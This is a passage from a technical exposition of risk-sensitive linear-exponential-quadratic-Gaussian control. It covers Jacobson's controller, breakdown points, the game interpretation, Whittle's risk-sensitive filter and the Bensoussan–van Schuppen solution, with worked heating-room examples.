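Few stochastic control problems have solutions that a fixed, finite set of numbers can describe. Bensoussan and van Schuppen gave this as one reason to study the exponential criterion, since control theorists wanted to know which systems and costs lead to controllers that a finite-dimensional algorithm can implement.

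### A gain that depends on the noise

In the heating problem with three hours to go and a room 2 degrees too warm, the LQG control is −1.23 degrees whether σ is 1 or 2. The risk-averse control with θ = 0.1 is −1.33 degrees when σ = 1 and −1.74 when σ = 2. It is still a linear function of the state, but its gain depends on W.

For this reason Jacobson concluded that the certainty equivalence principle does not hold. Setting all future noise to zero gives the right gain in the LQG problem but the wrong one here. Whittle later found a modified form of certainty equivalence that this problem satisfies. *Risk Sensitive, Nonlinear Optimal Control* (2015) points out that Jacobson's controller is no harder to compute than the LQG one. The extra work is one matrix inversion per step.

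The breakdown point falls as the task gets longer. With σ = 1, it is θ = 1 when only the last hour remains. With two hours left, Π has grown from 1 to (3 − θ)/(2 − θ) by the time the recursion reaches the earlier hour, so the condition θΠ < 1 fails from θ = 0.586 onwards. The breakdown point is 0.519 with three hours left and 0.504 with four, and it approaches 0.5 as the horizon grows.

### The heating problem over a long horizon

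Over many hours Π settles at a fixed value, which solves the Riccati equation with Π on both sides. For the heating problem with W = 1, the equation is

Π = 1 + Π/(1 + (1 − θ)Π).

Multiplying out gives

Π² − Π − 1/(1 − θ) = 0,  u = −(Π − 1)x.

At θ = 0 the positive root is 1.618, the LQG value. At θ = 0.25 it is 1.758, and the gain rises from 0.618 to 0.758. At θ = 0.5, the breakdown point, the root is 2 and θΠ reaches 1. For θ below 0.5, the risk-sensitive cost per hour is −(1/θ) log(1 − θΠ).

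| θ | Optimal gain | J per hour, optimal gain | J per hour, LQG gain | Mean cost per hour, optimal gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.366 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 1.90 |
| 0 | 0.618 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.62 |
| 0.1 | 0.667 | 1.82 | 1.83 | 1.63 |
| 0.25 | 0.758 | 2.32 | 2.62 | 1.67 |
| 0.4 | 0.884 | 3.50 | infinite | 1.81 |
| 0.5 | 1 (limit) | infinite | infinite | 2 |

At θ = 0.25 the risk-averse gain lowers the risk-sensitive cost from 2.62 to 2.32 per hour and raises the mean cost by only about 3 per cent. The higher gain uses more heating and cooling but shortens the periods when the room is too warm or too cold. The risk-averse controller leaves 24 per cent of a temperature error for the next hour, compared with 38 per cent for the LQG controller. The variance of the total cost per hour falls from 7.02 to 6.29. On a vehicle-steering model, Teng and colleagues found that designing directly for the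 mean and variance of the cost can achieve lower values of both than LEQG controllers.

At θ = 0.1 the choice of gain hardly matters, but at 0.4 the LQG gain has infinite cost. To find where this starts, fix any gain L between 0 and 1 and integrate over the noise as before. The coefficient Π for this controller satisfies

Π = 1 + L² + (1 − L)²Π/(1 − θΠ).

This quadratic equation in Π has no real solution when θ is above L²/(1 + L²). This limit is 0.276 for the LQG gain, slightly above the 0.25 in the table, and 0.5 for L = 1. Gains above 1 overshoot and lower the limit again, so 0.5 is the highest limit any controller can reach.

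When L = 1, the controller cancels the whole error every hour, so the next error is the new noise w. This error adds w² to the cost for discomfort and w² for the correction, so E exp(θ · 2w²/2) is finite only if θ < 0.5. The same threshold gives the system's best attenuation level in H-infinity control, γ = √2.

### A game against the noise

Jacobson showed that the same controllers solve a problem with no randomness in it. Replace the noise by an opponent who chooses w_t to make the cost large, but who pays for each disturbance. The controller minimises, and the opponent maximises,

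Σ[x_t'Qx_t + u_t'Ru_t − (1/θ)w_t'W⁻¹w_t] + x_T'Q_T x_T.

For positive θ, the last term in the sum is a quadratic penalty on disturbances. The penalty is smaller in directions where the noise is large, and a higher θ reduces it in every direction.

Suppose again that the remaining cost is Πx² with one state variable, and that the controller has already fixed m = Ax + Bu. Completing the square in w gives

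Π(m + w)² − w²/(θW) = Π̃m² − (1/(θW) − Π)(w − w*)²,  w* = θWΠ̃m,

with Π̃ = Π/(1 − θWΠ) as before. If θWΠ < 1, the opponent's best choice is w*, which leaves Π̃m². The controller then faces exactly the minimisation of the LEQG problem, so the Riccati equation and the gain are the same. If θWΠ ≥ 1, the opponent gains more from a larger disturbance than it costs, and can raise the total without limit. The breakdown point of the stochastic problem is therefore also the point at which the game has no finite value.

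The match is exact because integrating a Gaussian over w gives the same answer, up to the width factor, as choosing the w that maximises the exponent. For other noise distributions, or for nonlinear dynamics, the integral and the maximum generally differ by more than a constant.

At θ = 0.25 and W = 1, the opponent in the heating game incurs a penalty of 4w² for a disturbance w. If the room is 2 degrees too warm, the controller orders a change of −1.52 degrees and the opponent adds 0.38, so the next error is 0.86 degrees instead of 0.48. Over the whole game, the cost minus the opponent's penalties is 7.03. If the controller used the LQG gain, the opponent could raise this to 7.69.

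The opponent is only a way of computing the gain. In the real system w still has mean zero, so the room does not drift in the direction that raises the cost. The game and the noisy system also have different total costs. A game that starts at exactly 20 degrees has a value of zero, because the opponent's best disturbance is proportional to m, which is zero. The noisy system still accumulates a cost of 2.32 per hour, which comes from the width factors.

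### Pursuit and evasion

Games of this kind already had a theory. In a pursuit-evasion game, a pursuer such as a missile tries to end close to an evader, who tries to keep the final distance large, and both pay a quadratic price for their effort. Willman (1968), in *Formal Solutions for a Class of Stochastic Pursuit-Evasion Games*, credited Ho, Bryson and Baron with the solution in 1965 for players who both know the exact state. Both players' controls are linear in the state, and one Riccati equation supplies both gains. In one variable its solution S satisfies

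1/S(t) = 1/S_f + (g_p − g_e)(t_f − t),

where S_f is the weight on the final distance, t_f is the final time, and g_p and g_e measure how much movement the pursuer and the evader get for their effort. If the evader is the more agile, S becomes infinite once the remaining time reaches 1/(S_f(g_e − g_p)). For longer games no solution exists. In the LEQG problem, θW takes the place of the evader's term. The Riccati equation itself was therefore not new in 1973, but Jacobson had found a stochastic problem that leads to it.

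Willman also considered the case where both players know only the starting state and must act without seeing each other. The condition for a solution becomes stricter because the pursuer's term drops out. Willman's informal explanation was that the lack of information hurts the pursuer more than the evader.

The risk-sensitive heating problem behaves in the same way. If the controller must fix all its orders in advance, the uncontrollable part of the cost with two hours left is w_0² + (w_0 + w_1)², and its exponential has a finite mean only if θ < 0.382. With feedback the limit was 0.586. With three hours left, the limit is 0.198 without feedback and 0.519 with it, and over a long horizon these tend to 0 and 0.5. Risk aversion is therefore possible over a long horizon only with feedback, because without it early disturbances stay in the state and add to later ones.

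### Negative θ

When θ is negative, the term −(1/θ)w'W⁻¹w is positive and adds to the cost. The second player is still penalized for disturbances but now minimizes the total cost, as the controller does. This is Jacobson's cooperative game, which gives the risk-seeking controller, while the noncooperative game gives the risk-averse one. At θ = 0, the penalty on disturbances is infinite, so the second player introduces none and the solution is the LQG gain.

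At θ = −1 in the heating problem, the penalty is w² for the helper and u² for the controller, so they share the work equally. When the room is 2 degrees too warm, the controller applies −0.73 degrees, as if the weather would supply another −0.73. The weather actually contributes nothing on average, so the mean cost in the table rises to 1.90 per hour, more than at θ = 0.4.

Relying on a helper can be dangerous when the plant is unstable. With dynamics x_{t+1} = 2x_t + u_t + w_t and the same cost and noise, an error doubles at every step without control. The LQG gain of 1.618 shrinks the error to 0.382 of its size per step. At θ = −1 the optimal gain is only 0.843, so the error still grows by a factor of 1.157 per step. The second player's help would bring the error under control, but random noise does not. The optimal controller fails to stabilise this plant whenever θ is −2/3 or lower.

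The risk-sensitive cost stays finite, at 1.30 per step, so it does not reveal this. With θ = −1 the controller maximises the mean of exp(−C/2), which is close to zero for any large cost. Runs with costs of 100 and a million therefore count almost equally, and the controller does best by relying on the rare runs in which the noise keeps the state small. Jacobson's paper ends with a discussion of stability over a long horizon. The example gives engineers a strong reason not to use negative θ on an unstable plant without checking the closed loop separately.

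### The same equation in continuous time

In continuous time the system is dx = (Ax + Bu)dt + F dβ, where β is Brownian motion, the continuous counterpart of independent Gaussian noise, and W = FF' is the noise covariance per unit of time. Over a short interval δ the noise has covariance Wδ, and (Π⁻¹ − θWδ)⁻¹ is approximately Π + θδΠWΠ. Adding this to the usual LQG terms and letting δ shrink gives

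−dΠ/dt = A'Π + ΠA + Q − Π(BR⁻¹B' − θW)Π,  u = −R⁻¹B'Πx.

The only difference from the LQG equation is the term θΠWΠ. Duncan and Pasik-Duncan, in *Some Results on Optimal Control for a Partially Observed Linear Stochastic System*, say that Jacobson got this result by finding a smooth solution of the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation, the partial differential equation that takes the place of the dynamic programming recursion in continuous time. Their proof avoids that equation and shows where the extra term comes from. They wrote it for noisy measurements, but the idea is easier to follow when the state is known.

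Apply Itô's formula, the chain rule for Brownian motion, to x'Πx, and use the Riccati equation to simplify. The cost becomes

C = x_0'Π_0x_0 + ∫tr(ΠW)dt + ∫(u + R⁻¹B'Πx)'R(u + R⁻¹B'Πx)dt + M,

M = 2∫x'ΠF dβ − θ∫x'ΠWΠx dt.

The first integral does not depend on the control. The second is never negative, and it is zero when u = −R⁻¹B'Πx. The remainder M is random, and its first part has mean zero. The exponential of that part does not have mean one, for the same reason that exp(z) has a mean above one when z is Gaussian with mean zero. The second part of M, which comes from the extra term in the Riccati equation, corrects for this exactly, so exp(θM/2) has mean one under the usual technical conditions.

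A positive random variable with mean one can be used to reweight one probability distribution into another. Under the reweighted distribution, M disappears from the problem, and the controller minimizes the cost by making the squared term zero. The minimum is J = x_0'Π_0x_0 + ∫tr(ΠW)dt. The reweighting also gives the noise a drift of θWΠx, which is the disturbance that the opponent chooses in the continuous-time game. The same calculation therefore connects the exponential cost to the game, because weighting costly outcomes exponentially makes the noise appear to push the state in the costly direction.

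### Steering to a given covariance

In Jacobson's formulation, the designer assigns a cost to the final error. In some problems it is more natural to specify the spread of the final state. This task is called covariance steering, and Cherian and colleagues gave a risk-sensitive version of it in 2026. The state starts with covariance Σ_0 and must have covariance Σ_1 at a fixed final time. This constraint replaces the terminal cost.

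Their controller has the same form, u = −R⁻¹B'Πx, with the same Riccati equation for Π. The difficulty is that Π is unknown at both ends. The covariance Σ of the state satisfies

dΣ/dt = (A − BR⁻¹B'Π)Σ + Σ(A − BR⁻¹B'Π)' + W,

and one has to find the initial Π for which Σ ends at Σ_1. When θ = 0 and the noise enters through the same channel as the control, so that W = BR⁻¹B', this reduces to a quadratic matrix equation with two roots. Only one root gives a solution that remains finite up to the deadline. For other values of θ, the term θΠWΠ destroys the symmetry behind this reduction, and in general there is no closed formula.

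For the same-channel case, Cherian and colleagues prove that when θ is close to zero, the equations have exactly one solution near the risk-neutral one, and that it varies smoothly with θ. They suspect the result extends further. In an example with a position, a velocity and a controlled force, they found solutions for θ from −1 to 1 using Newton's method. With larger θ, the state was less spread out before the deadline and the optimal cost was higher.

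However, these equations do not always give the lowest risk-sensitive cost. One example is dx = u dt + dβ over one unit of time, with cost ∫u²dt and a required variance of 1 at both ends. At θ = 1, the quadratic term in the Riccati equation vanishes, the solution is the constant gain 0.5, and J is 0.277. The risk-neutral steering controller, with gain 1/(2.618 − t), meets the same two variances and has a lower J of 0.271 at the same θ.

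The discrepancy comes from the final condition. Jacobson's problem puts the weight on the final state inside the exponential with the rest of the cost, but a required covariance constrains the actual distribution of the state, so its multiplier belongs outside the exponential. The equations of Cherian and colleagues solve an LEQG problem with a terminal weight, 0.5 in this example, that happens to produce the right covariance. This is still a usable way to choose the weight, and the distinction disappears at θ = 0.

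### Positive cones

Al Ahdab and Leth (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Stochastic Optimal Control on Positive Cones*, place the LEQG problem in a larger family. Their systems have states that must stay in a cone, such as amounts of pollutant, which cannot be negative. The optimal cost in these systems is a linear function of the state plus a constant. The LEQG cost is quadratic, but it becomes linear if one takes the matrix X = xx' as the state, because x'Qx is the sum of the entries of X, each multiplied by the matching entry of Q. The matrices of this kind lie in the cone of positive semidefinite matrices. With Gaussian noise, the general recursion on this cone turns into Jacobson's Riccati equation. (Their risk parameter is θ/2, and the values below are in terms of θ.)

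One benefit is a simple test for whether θ is below the breakdown point. Al Ahdab and Leth prove that a stationary solution exists exactly when some trial value is at least as large as the result of applying one step of the recursion to it. In the heating problem with θ = 0.4, the trial value Π = 2 satisfies θΠ < 1, and one step gives 1 + 2/(1 + 0.6 × 2) = 1.91, which is below 2. This alone proves that the long-run cost is finite and that the true Π, 1.88, is no larger than 2.

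When θ is positive, the recursion may have more than one fixed point, even in a linear system with Gaussian noise. In the heating problem with the gain fixed at its LQG value and θ = 0.25, the equation for Π has two solutions, 1.92 and 2.88, and both satisfy θΠ < 1. Al Ahdab and Leth show that the smallest fixed point gives the average cost, and that the recursion converges to it when started from zero. When θ is zero or negative, the fixed point is unique if a large initial state can always be detected from the accumulated cost.

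Under a similar condition, they also bound the expected size of the state for all time, but only when θ is zero or positive. When θ is negative, their argument fails, and the unstable plant above shows that the bound itself can fail too.

They also extend the game to non-Gaussian noise. If the noise enters both the dynamics and the cost linearly, and the optimal cost is linear in the state, the risk-averse problem is again equivalent to a deterministic game. The penalty for a disturbance is 2/θ times the Cramér rate function, which measures how unlikely it is for the average of many independent noise terms to equal a given value. For Gaussian noise, this is the usual quadratic penalty. For Poisson noise with mean μ, which counts random events, the penalty for a disturbance d is (2/θ)(d log(d/μ) − d + μ). If the mean is 1, the penalty for a count of 2 is 0.77/θ, compared with 1/θ for Gaussian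 noise of the same variance, and negative counts are impossible.

In the heating problem, more risk aversion always means a higher gain, because the room is noisy whatever the heater does and a cautious controller works harder to limit the effect of the noise. In the wastewater example of Al Ahdab and Leth, more risk aversion means less control, because the control itself adds randomness. An operator can leave pollutant in two tanks, where a fifth of it decays at each step, or send it to a reactor. Treatment in the reactor removes it faster but uses up filters at random, and the expected number of replacements is proportional to the amount treated. A risk-neutral operator treats only the first tank, where storage costs more. The operator treats neither tank when θ is above 0.644 and both when θ is below −0.522.

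## Speyer, Whittle and Bensoussan, 1974–1985: control from noisy measurements

Jacobson's controller needs the exact state at every step, but most real controllers have only noisy sensor readings. In the LQG problem, the controller can handle this noise by applying the known-state gain to the Kalman filter's estimate. Researchers did not find a similarly simple solution to the LEQG problem until the early 1980s.

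The readings are y_t = Hx_t + v_t, where the matrix H describes what the sensors measure and v_t is Gaussian sensor noise with covariance N. The process noise w_t, which disturbs the state, has covariance W as before.

### Hidden costs

The difficulty comes from costs that the system has already incurred. In the LQG problem, the total cost is a sum, and the controller can ignore past costs because no later control can change them. The exponential turns this sum into a product:

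exp(θC/2) = exp(θ × past cost/2) × exp(θ × future cost/2).

If the controller knows the past states, the first factor is a known number and does not affect the choice. If the states are hidden, the past cost is also uncertain and usually correlated with the present state.

Suppose the readings leave two equally likely histories for a room. In one, the room was 3 degrees too warm an hour ago and is 1 degree too warm now. In the other, it was at the target an hour ago and is 1 degree too cold now. The present deviations average zero, so an LQG controller would do nothing. But the first history has accumulated 9 more units of cost, so at θ = 0.1 its exponential weight is larger by a factor of exp(0.45) = 1.57. It therefore gets 61 per cent of the total weight, and the weighted average is 0.22 degrees too warm. A risk-averse controller cools the room slightly, because any further cost in the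 first history would add to an already high total.

The ordinary estimate of the present state is therefore not enough, and it was unclear how much past data the controller had to store.

### Special cases

In *Optimization of stochastic linear systems with additive measurement and process noise* (1974), Speyer, Deyst and Jacobson derived a general controller that is linear but acts on the smoothed history, which contains an estimate of every state from the start to the present. Its gain matrix includes the error covariance of that whole history. For a system with four state variables, the history has about 4,000 entries after 1,000 steps, and each new reading can change all of them. The controller is hard to implement because the memory it needs keeps growing as it runs.

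They found two cases with a simpler solution. In the first, the cost depends only on the control effort and the final state. The past controls are known, so the past cost is known too. The current Kalman estimate is therefore sufficient for choosing the control, although the gain depends on that estimate's error covariance.

In *An adaptive terminal guidance scheme based on an exponential cost criterion*, Speyer (1976) applied this case to homing missiles, where the final miss distance is what matters. The gain combines two matrices. A computer can calculate one before launch, working backwards from interception. The other is the error variance of the state estimate, which the filter calculates forwards in time. If the missile also estimates the quality of its measurements in flight, the guidance law adapts to that quality, whereas the gain of an LQG guidance law does not depend on it.

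The second case allows costs on all the states but has no process noise, so the initial state and the known controls determine the whole path. The past cost is then a quadratic function of one unknown vector, the initial state. Speyer and his co-authors obtained a controller that uses the current estimate and one additional vector, which depends on the path. Kumar and van Schuppen (1981) solved the continuous-time version in *On the optimal control of stochastic systems with an exponential-of-integral performance index*. Their controller uses the Kalman estimate together with a vector computed from past controls.

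Neither argument works when there is both process noise and a cost on intermediate states. Every step then adds a hidden disturbance, and the past cost depends on all these disturbances. According to Bensoussan and van Schuppen, people had long thought that the general problem had no finite-dimensional controller, meaning one that stores a fixed number of variables.

### Whittle's stress

Whittle (1981), in *Risk-sensitive linear/quadratic/gaussian control*, showed that such a controller exists in discrete time. The optimal control is linear in a state estimate produced by a modified Kalman filter.

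The probability density of all the noise is proportional to exp(−D/2), with

D = (x_0 − m_0)'M_0⁻¹(x_0 − m_0) + Σw_t'W⁻¹w_t + Σv_t'N⁻¹v_t,

where m_0 and M_0 are the mean and covariance of the initial state. D is large when the noise takes improbable values. In the expectation of exp(θC/2), this density multiplies the exponential cost, and the product is exp(θS/2) with

S = C − D/θ.

Whittle called S the stress. It is the objective of Jacobson's game with two further penalties, one for errors in the initial state and one for errors in the readings.

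As in Jacobson's game, maximising over a Gaussian variable gives the same result as averaging over it, up to a constant factor. *iRiSC* (Hammoud, Jordana and Righetti, 2021) starts its account of the proof at the final time, when all the readings have been taken. Averaging over the hidden states then amounts to maximising the stress S over them. One step earlier, the controller has yet to choose the last control and see the reading that follows it. The average over that reading again becomes a maximum, and the controller chooses the control that minimises this maximum. Working back to the present gives a sequence of alternating minimisations and maximisations of one quadratic function. For positive θ, the stress is minimised over the controls and maximised over everything unobserved. For negative θ, it is minimised over the unobserved quantities too.

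If θ is small enough, S is convex in the controls and concave in the unobserved quantities, so the order of minimisation and maximisation does not affect the result. *Stagewise Newton Method for Dynamic Game Control with Imperfect State Observation* (2022) expresses this as the equality of the game's lower and upper values. The maximisation over the present state x_t can therefore come last.

Once x_t is fixed, the stress splits into two parts that have no unknowns in common. The future stress consists of the costs from now on, minus the penalties on future noise. Its optimal value is x_t'Πx_t, with the same Π as in Jacobson's Riccati equation. The best choice for the future sensor noise is zero, because errors in the readings add a penalty and gain nothing. The past stress consists of the costs up to now minus the penalties on past noise, maximised over all the earlier states. It has the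 form

−(1/θ)(x_t − x̂)'V⁻¹(x_t − x̂) + constant,

so a mean x̂ and a covariance V summarise the whole past. Setting the derivative of the sum to zero gives V⁻¹(x_t − x̂) = θΠx_t, and therefore

x_t = (I − θVΠ)⁻¹x̂.

The optimal control is u_t = −L_t(I − θVΠ)⁻¹x̂, with Jacobson's gain L_t. This is an instance of Whittle's risk-sensitive certainty equivalence, in which the controller finds the best control for a known state and then applies it to the state that maximises the total stress. Many later papers call this state the minimum-stress estimate, although for positive θ it maximises the stress as defined here. Whittle stated the principle as a separate theorem in *The risk-sensitive certainty equivalence principle* (1986).

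### One reading from a thermometer

In the earlier thermometer example, the Kalman estimate was 1.5 degrees too warm. If the prediction and the reading each have an error variance of 1, the estimate has a variance of 0.5. Suppose this is the first reading, so there are no past costs, and x̂ = 1.5 and V = 0.5. Three hours remain, the weather noise has variance 1, and θ = 0.1.

Jacobson's recursion gives Π = 1.663 and a gain of 0.663. The stress-maximising state is

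1.5/(1 − 0.1 × 0.5 × 1.663) = 1.64 degrees,

and the optimal order is −0.663 × 1.64 = −1.08 degrees. The LQG order was −0.92. Applying Jacobson's gain directly to the Kalman estimate would give −0.99, so the higher gain and the shifted estimate each account for about half of the difference.

Moving the state from 1.5 to 1.64 raises the future stress from 3.74 to 4.45, while the penalty for departing from the estimate is 0.37. Moving it further would add more to the penalty than to the future stress.

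With one state variable, the shift is always away from the target, and it is zero if the estimate is exactly on target. Its size depends on how uncertain the estimate is and how heavily an error would be penalized. If a controller heats two separate rooms, each estimated to be 1 degree too warm, with Π = 1.5 for both but error variances of 0.1 and 2, it treats them as 1.02 and 1.43 degrees too warm. It therefore makes the larger correction in the room whose temperature is less certain.

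### A filter that contains the cost

After the first hour there are past costs, and the filter has to include them. To get from one hour to the next, it takes three steps:

1. Add the state cost of the hour to the past stress. This changes the mean to x̃ = (I − θVQ)⁻¹x̂ and the covariance to Ṽ = (V⁻¹ − θQ)⁻¹.
2. Predict the next state. The mean is m = Ax̃ + Bu and the covariance is M = AṼA' + W.
3. Correct the prediction with the new reading y. The covariance becomes V = (M⁻¹ + H'N⁻¹H)⁻¹ and the mean becomes x̂ = m + VH'N⁻¹(y − Hm).

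The last two steps are the ordinary Kalman filter. The first step is new, and it disappears if θ = 0 or Q = 0. Speyer's missile could use an ordinary filter because Q = 0 in that problem.

In the heating example, the controller has just ordered −1.08 degrees. An ordinary filter would predict 1.5 − 1.08 = 0.42 degrees for the next hour, with variance 1.5. The risk-sensitive filter first raises 1.5 to 1.5/(1 − 0.05) = 1.58, and so predicts 0.49 degrees with variance 1.53. It gives more weight to histories in which the room was warmer than the estimate during the first hour, because the cost of that hour was then higher. Therefore x̂ is the most probable temperature only when θ = 0.

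Over a long horizon Π, M and V settle at fixed values. With a thermometer error of variance 1, the equation for M is

M = 1 + M/(1 + (1 − θ)M),

which is the same as the equation for Π in the known-state problem. For θ = 0.1 both are 1.667. The coincidence comes from the symmetrical numbers in this example, in which the weights on discomfort and effort and both noise variances are all 1. In general, sensor noise has the same role in the filter as control effort has in the regulator.

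| θ | Gain for a known state | Factor 1/(1 − θVΠ) | Order per degree of x̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.618 | 1 | 0.618 |
| 0.1 | 0.667 | 1.12 | 0.744 |
| 0.2 | 0.725 | 1.28 | 0.927 |
| 0.3 | 0.796 | 1.53 | 1.216 |

At θ = 0.3 the controller orders more than the whole estimated error. With exact measurements no useful gain in this problem exceeded 1.

### The coupling condition

The maximum over x_t exists only if V⁻¹ − θΠ is positive definite. Equivalently, the spectral radius of VΠ (the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues) must be below 1/θ. This condition couples estimation and control, because an uncertainty that would be acceptable when future costs are low can be too large when they are high. H-infinity control has a similar condition.

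The risk-sensitive cost is finite only if the condition also holds at every later step up to the final time. At those steps, the condition uses M, the covariance before the reading, because the controller has to allow for every reading the thermometer might give. In the long-run heating problem with a thermometer variance of 1, this requires θMΠ < 1, which fails once θ reaches 0.308. With exact measurements, the breakdown point was θ = 0.5.

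| Standard deviation of the thermometer error | Long-run breakdown point |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 degrees | 0.426 |
| 1 degree | 0.308 |
| 2 degrees | 0.155 |

A better sensor thus allows more risk aversion, as feedback did in the comparison with orders fixed in advance. The condition also limits how uncertain the initial temperature can be. At θ = 0.1 and over a long horizon, the initial variance must be below 6. If it is larger, the risk-sensitive cost is infinite before the first reading, however accurate the thermometer is.

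The filter's own recursion can also fail. *A Contraction Analysis of the Convergence of Risk-Sensitive Filters* (2013) extends Whittle's one-variable analysis to several variables and derives two conditions. The first limits θ so that any two starting covariances move closer together over a long enough block of steps. The second jointly limits θ and the initial error variance so that the covariance stays positive definite at all times.

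### Optimism, pessimism and breakdown

Whittle described the effect of θ by comparing a risk-averse controller to a pessimist, who expects the unknown quantities to take values that are bad for the controller, and a risk-seeking one to an optimist. At θ = −0.1, the optimist in the thermometer example treats the room as 1.39 degrees too warm, although the estimate is 1.5, and orders a correction of only −0.80 degrees. The two controllers have the same reading and the same probabilities, and differ only in how they weight the possible costs.

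Vitale (2013), in *Pessimistic Optimal Choice for Risk-averse Agents*, applied Whittle's method to a central bank that sets interest rates to control inflation. The risk-averse bank, which acts pessimistically, reacts more strongly to economic news than a risk-neutral one, and inflation varies less. Even if it cares only about inflation, the risk-averse bank may expect inflation to miss the target, whereas a risk-neutral bank with the same goal always sets interest rates so that its forecast equals the target.

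Whittle called the point at which the cost becomes infinite "neurotic breakdown". Vitale interprets this as the decision maker becoming so pessimistic that control seems useless. An optimistic decision maker, for whom θ is negative, has no breakdown point if costs are never negative, because exp(θC/2) is then at most 1 and its expectation is finite.

*State-Output Risk-Constrained Quadratic Control of Partially Observed Linear Systems* (2022) lists breakdown among the practical drawbacks of LEQG control, because values of θ above a threshold lead to unstable controllers, which makes θ hard to tune. In the heating problem, as θ increases, the risk-sensitive cost becomes infinite before the controller becomes unstable. At θ = 0.4, beyond the breakdown point of 0.308, the formulas still produce a controller with a gain of 1.74 degrees per degree of x̂. It keeps the room stable, but its risk-sensitive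 cost is infinite. At θ = 0.5 the gain is 3 degrees per degree, and the temperature swings between too warm and too cold with growing amplitude. A designer should therefore check the coupling condition directly, since neither a finite gain nor a stable simulation guarantees that it holds.

The same paper criticizes the LEQG solution for requiring Gaussian noise and being unable to represent skewed distributions. The method depends on Gaussian noise because multiplying a Gaussian density by the exponential of a quadratic gives another function of Gaussian shape, so two parameters, x̂ and V, are enough to describe it at every step. With other noise distributions, the shape generally changes from step to step.

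### A hopping robot

Whittle's two recursions have become useful in robotics, where engineers approximate a nonlinear system with a linear one around a planned motion. Hammoud and colleagues computed the plan and its feedback gains in advance, so during the motion the robot only updates the filter and corrects the estimate. *Risk-Sensitive Extended Kalman Filter* (2023) uses the same structure for a controller that replans at every step.

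Hammoud and colleagues tested their method on a simulated one-legged hopper that had to raise its hip to a height of 2. They ran 1,000 simulations for each of three controllers. With θ = 0.5, the highest average hip position was 2.007, compared with 1.888 for a risk-neutral controller with an ordinary extended Kalman filter. The largest standard deviation of the accumulated cost was 0.035, compared with 0.132. A risk-seeking controller with θ = −10 made the hopper jump too high, reaching 2.380, and had the highest average cost.

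The risk-averse controller also had a lower average cost than the risk-neutral one. This could not happen in an exact linear-quadratic model, where the LQG controller has the lowest mean cost by definition. The simulated ground was far stiffer than in the planning model, with a spring constant of 100,000 instead of 500, so the advantage may come partly from this mismatch and partly from the linear approximation. The experiment therefore supports risk aversion as protection against model errors, but it does not isolate the effect of measurement noise. It also provides little evidence about risk-seeking in general, since −10 is a much more extreme value than 0.5.

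For nonlinear systems, replacing integrals by maxima is only an approximation, as Whittle (1991), in *A risk-sensitive maximum principle*, acknowledged.

### Bensoussan and van Schuppen's solution in continuous time

Bensoussan and van Schuppen solved the general problem in continuous time in a 1983 preprint, published as a journal article in 1985. The state follows dx = (Ax + Bu)dt + F dβ, with W = FF', and the measurements follow dy = Hx dt + dv, where v is a Brownian motion with covariance N per unit of time.

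Their method is a change of measure, a reweighting of probabilities like the one in the continuous-time proof for a known state. Under the new distribution, the signal y is pure noise and has no connection with the state. The weight that restores the original probabilities is

Λ = exp(∫x'H'N⁻¹dy − ½∫x'H'N⁻¹Hx dt).

It is large for the state paths that fit the readings well. The expected exponential cost is now the expectation of Λ exp(θC/2) under the new distribution. Both factors are exponentials of quadratic functions of the state, so their exponents can be added. The terms that are quadratic in x are

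−½∫x'(H'N⁻¹H − θQ)x dt.

The state cost θQ thus appears in the same place as the sensor information H'N⁻¹H but with the opposite sign, so for a risk-averse controller it acts like a loss of information.

The next step is to hold the readings and the controls fixed and average over the state paths that end at x. The result is a function of Gaussian shape, with a centre x̂ and a covariance V that satisfy

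dx̂ = (Ax̂ + Bu)dt + θVQx̂ dt + VH'N⁻¹(dy − Hx̂ dt),

dV/dt = AV + VA' + W − V(H'N⁻¹H − θQ)V.

Without the terms in θ, this is the continuous-time Kalman filter. Those terms make the Gaussian function depend on the cost, so it is generally not the conditional density of the state given the measurements. The function is an early example of an information state, which is computed from past measurements and controls and is sufficient for choosing the optimal control.

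The controller knows x̂ exactly, so the problem is now one with full information. A second reweighting turns dy − Hx̂ dt into Brownian noise. The new state x̂ has the drift matrix A + θVQ in place of A, and the covariance of its noise is VH'N⁻¹HV in place of W. The cost is the original one with x̂ in place of x, plus terms that no control can affect and a larger weight on the final state. This is Jacobson's problem with different matrices, and its solution is

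u = −R⁻¹B'Γx̂,

−dΓ/dt = (A + θVQ)'Γ + Γ(A + θVQ) + Q − Γ(BR⁻¹B' − θVH'N⁻¹HV)Γ.

This looks unlike Whittle's answer but is the same controller in continuous time, because

Γ = Π(I − θVΠ)⁻¹.

Differentiating the right-hand side and inserting the Riccati equations for Π and V confirms this. Collings, James and Moore (1996), in *An Information-State Approach to Risk-Sensitive Tracking Problems*, applied the change of measure in discrete time without assuming any form of certainty equivalence. A substitution of this kind then turned their equations into Whittle's, so the two derivations support each other.

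Bensoussan and van Schuppen also proved a stronger form of optimality. Their control minimises the expected cost at the start and, at any later time, the conditional cost given the readings so far. The second property implies the first, but Kumar and van Schuppen had found an example in which the first holds without the second.

To guarantee a solution for V, they make the restrictive assumption that H'N⁻¹H − θQ has no negative eigenvalues. For positive θ, this excludes any vehicle that measures only its position but has a penalty on its velocity, because the sensor provides no direct information about velocity to offset the penalty. The condition is sufficient but not necessary.

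### The cost of a noisy sensor

Duncan and Pasik-Duncan thought that the complicated earlier solutions obscured the important features of the problem. They took the filter as given and completed the square in x̂, refining a technique that Duncan had used for a known state in 2013. If the initial state is known and there is no final cost, the minimum is

J = x_0'Γ_0x_0 + ∫tr(VQ)dt + ∫tr(ΓVH'N⁻¹HV)dt.

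The first integral is the cost of the estimation errors, and the second is the cost of controlling an estimate that changes with each new measurement.

Take dx = u dt + dβ and dy = x dt + dv, with Q, R, W and N all equal to 1. Over a long horizon Π and V are both 1/√(1 − θ), and the coupling condition becomes θ/(1 − θ) < 1. The breakdown point is therefore 0.5, compared with 1 for a known state. The cost per unit of time is

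J = 2√(1 − θ)/(1 − 2θ),

whereas for a known state it is 1/√(1 − θ). At θ = 0, the noisy sensor doubles the cost from 1 to 2. At θ = 0.25, it triples the cost from 1.15 to 3.46. A risk-averse designer should therefore be willing to pay more for a good sensor than a risk-neutral one.

At θ = 0.25, the controller is u = −1.73x̂. The gain of 1.73 is Jacobson's gain, 1.15, multiplied by the factor (1 − θVΠ)⁻¹, which is 1.5. This factor grows without limit as θ approaches 0.5. In the discrete-time heating problem, it is only 1.55 at the breakdown point, because the controller receives a new reading just before each control action.

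### Separation and certainty equivalence

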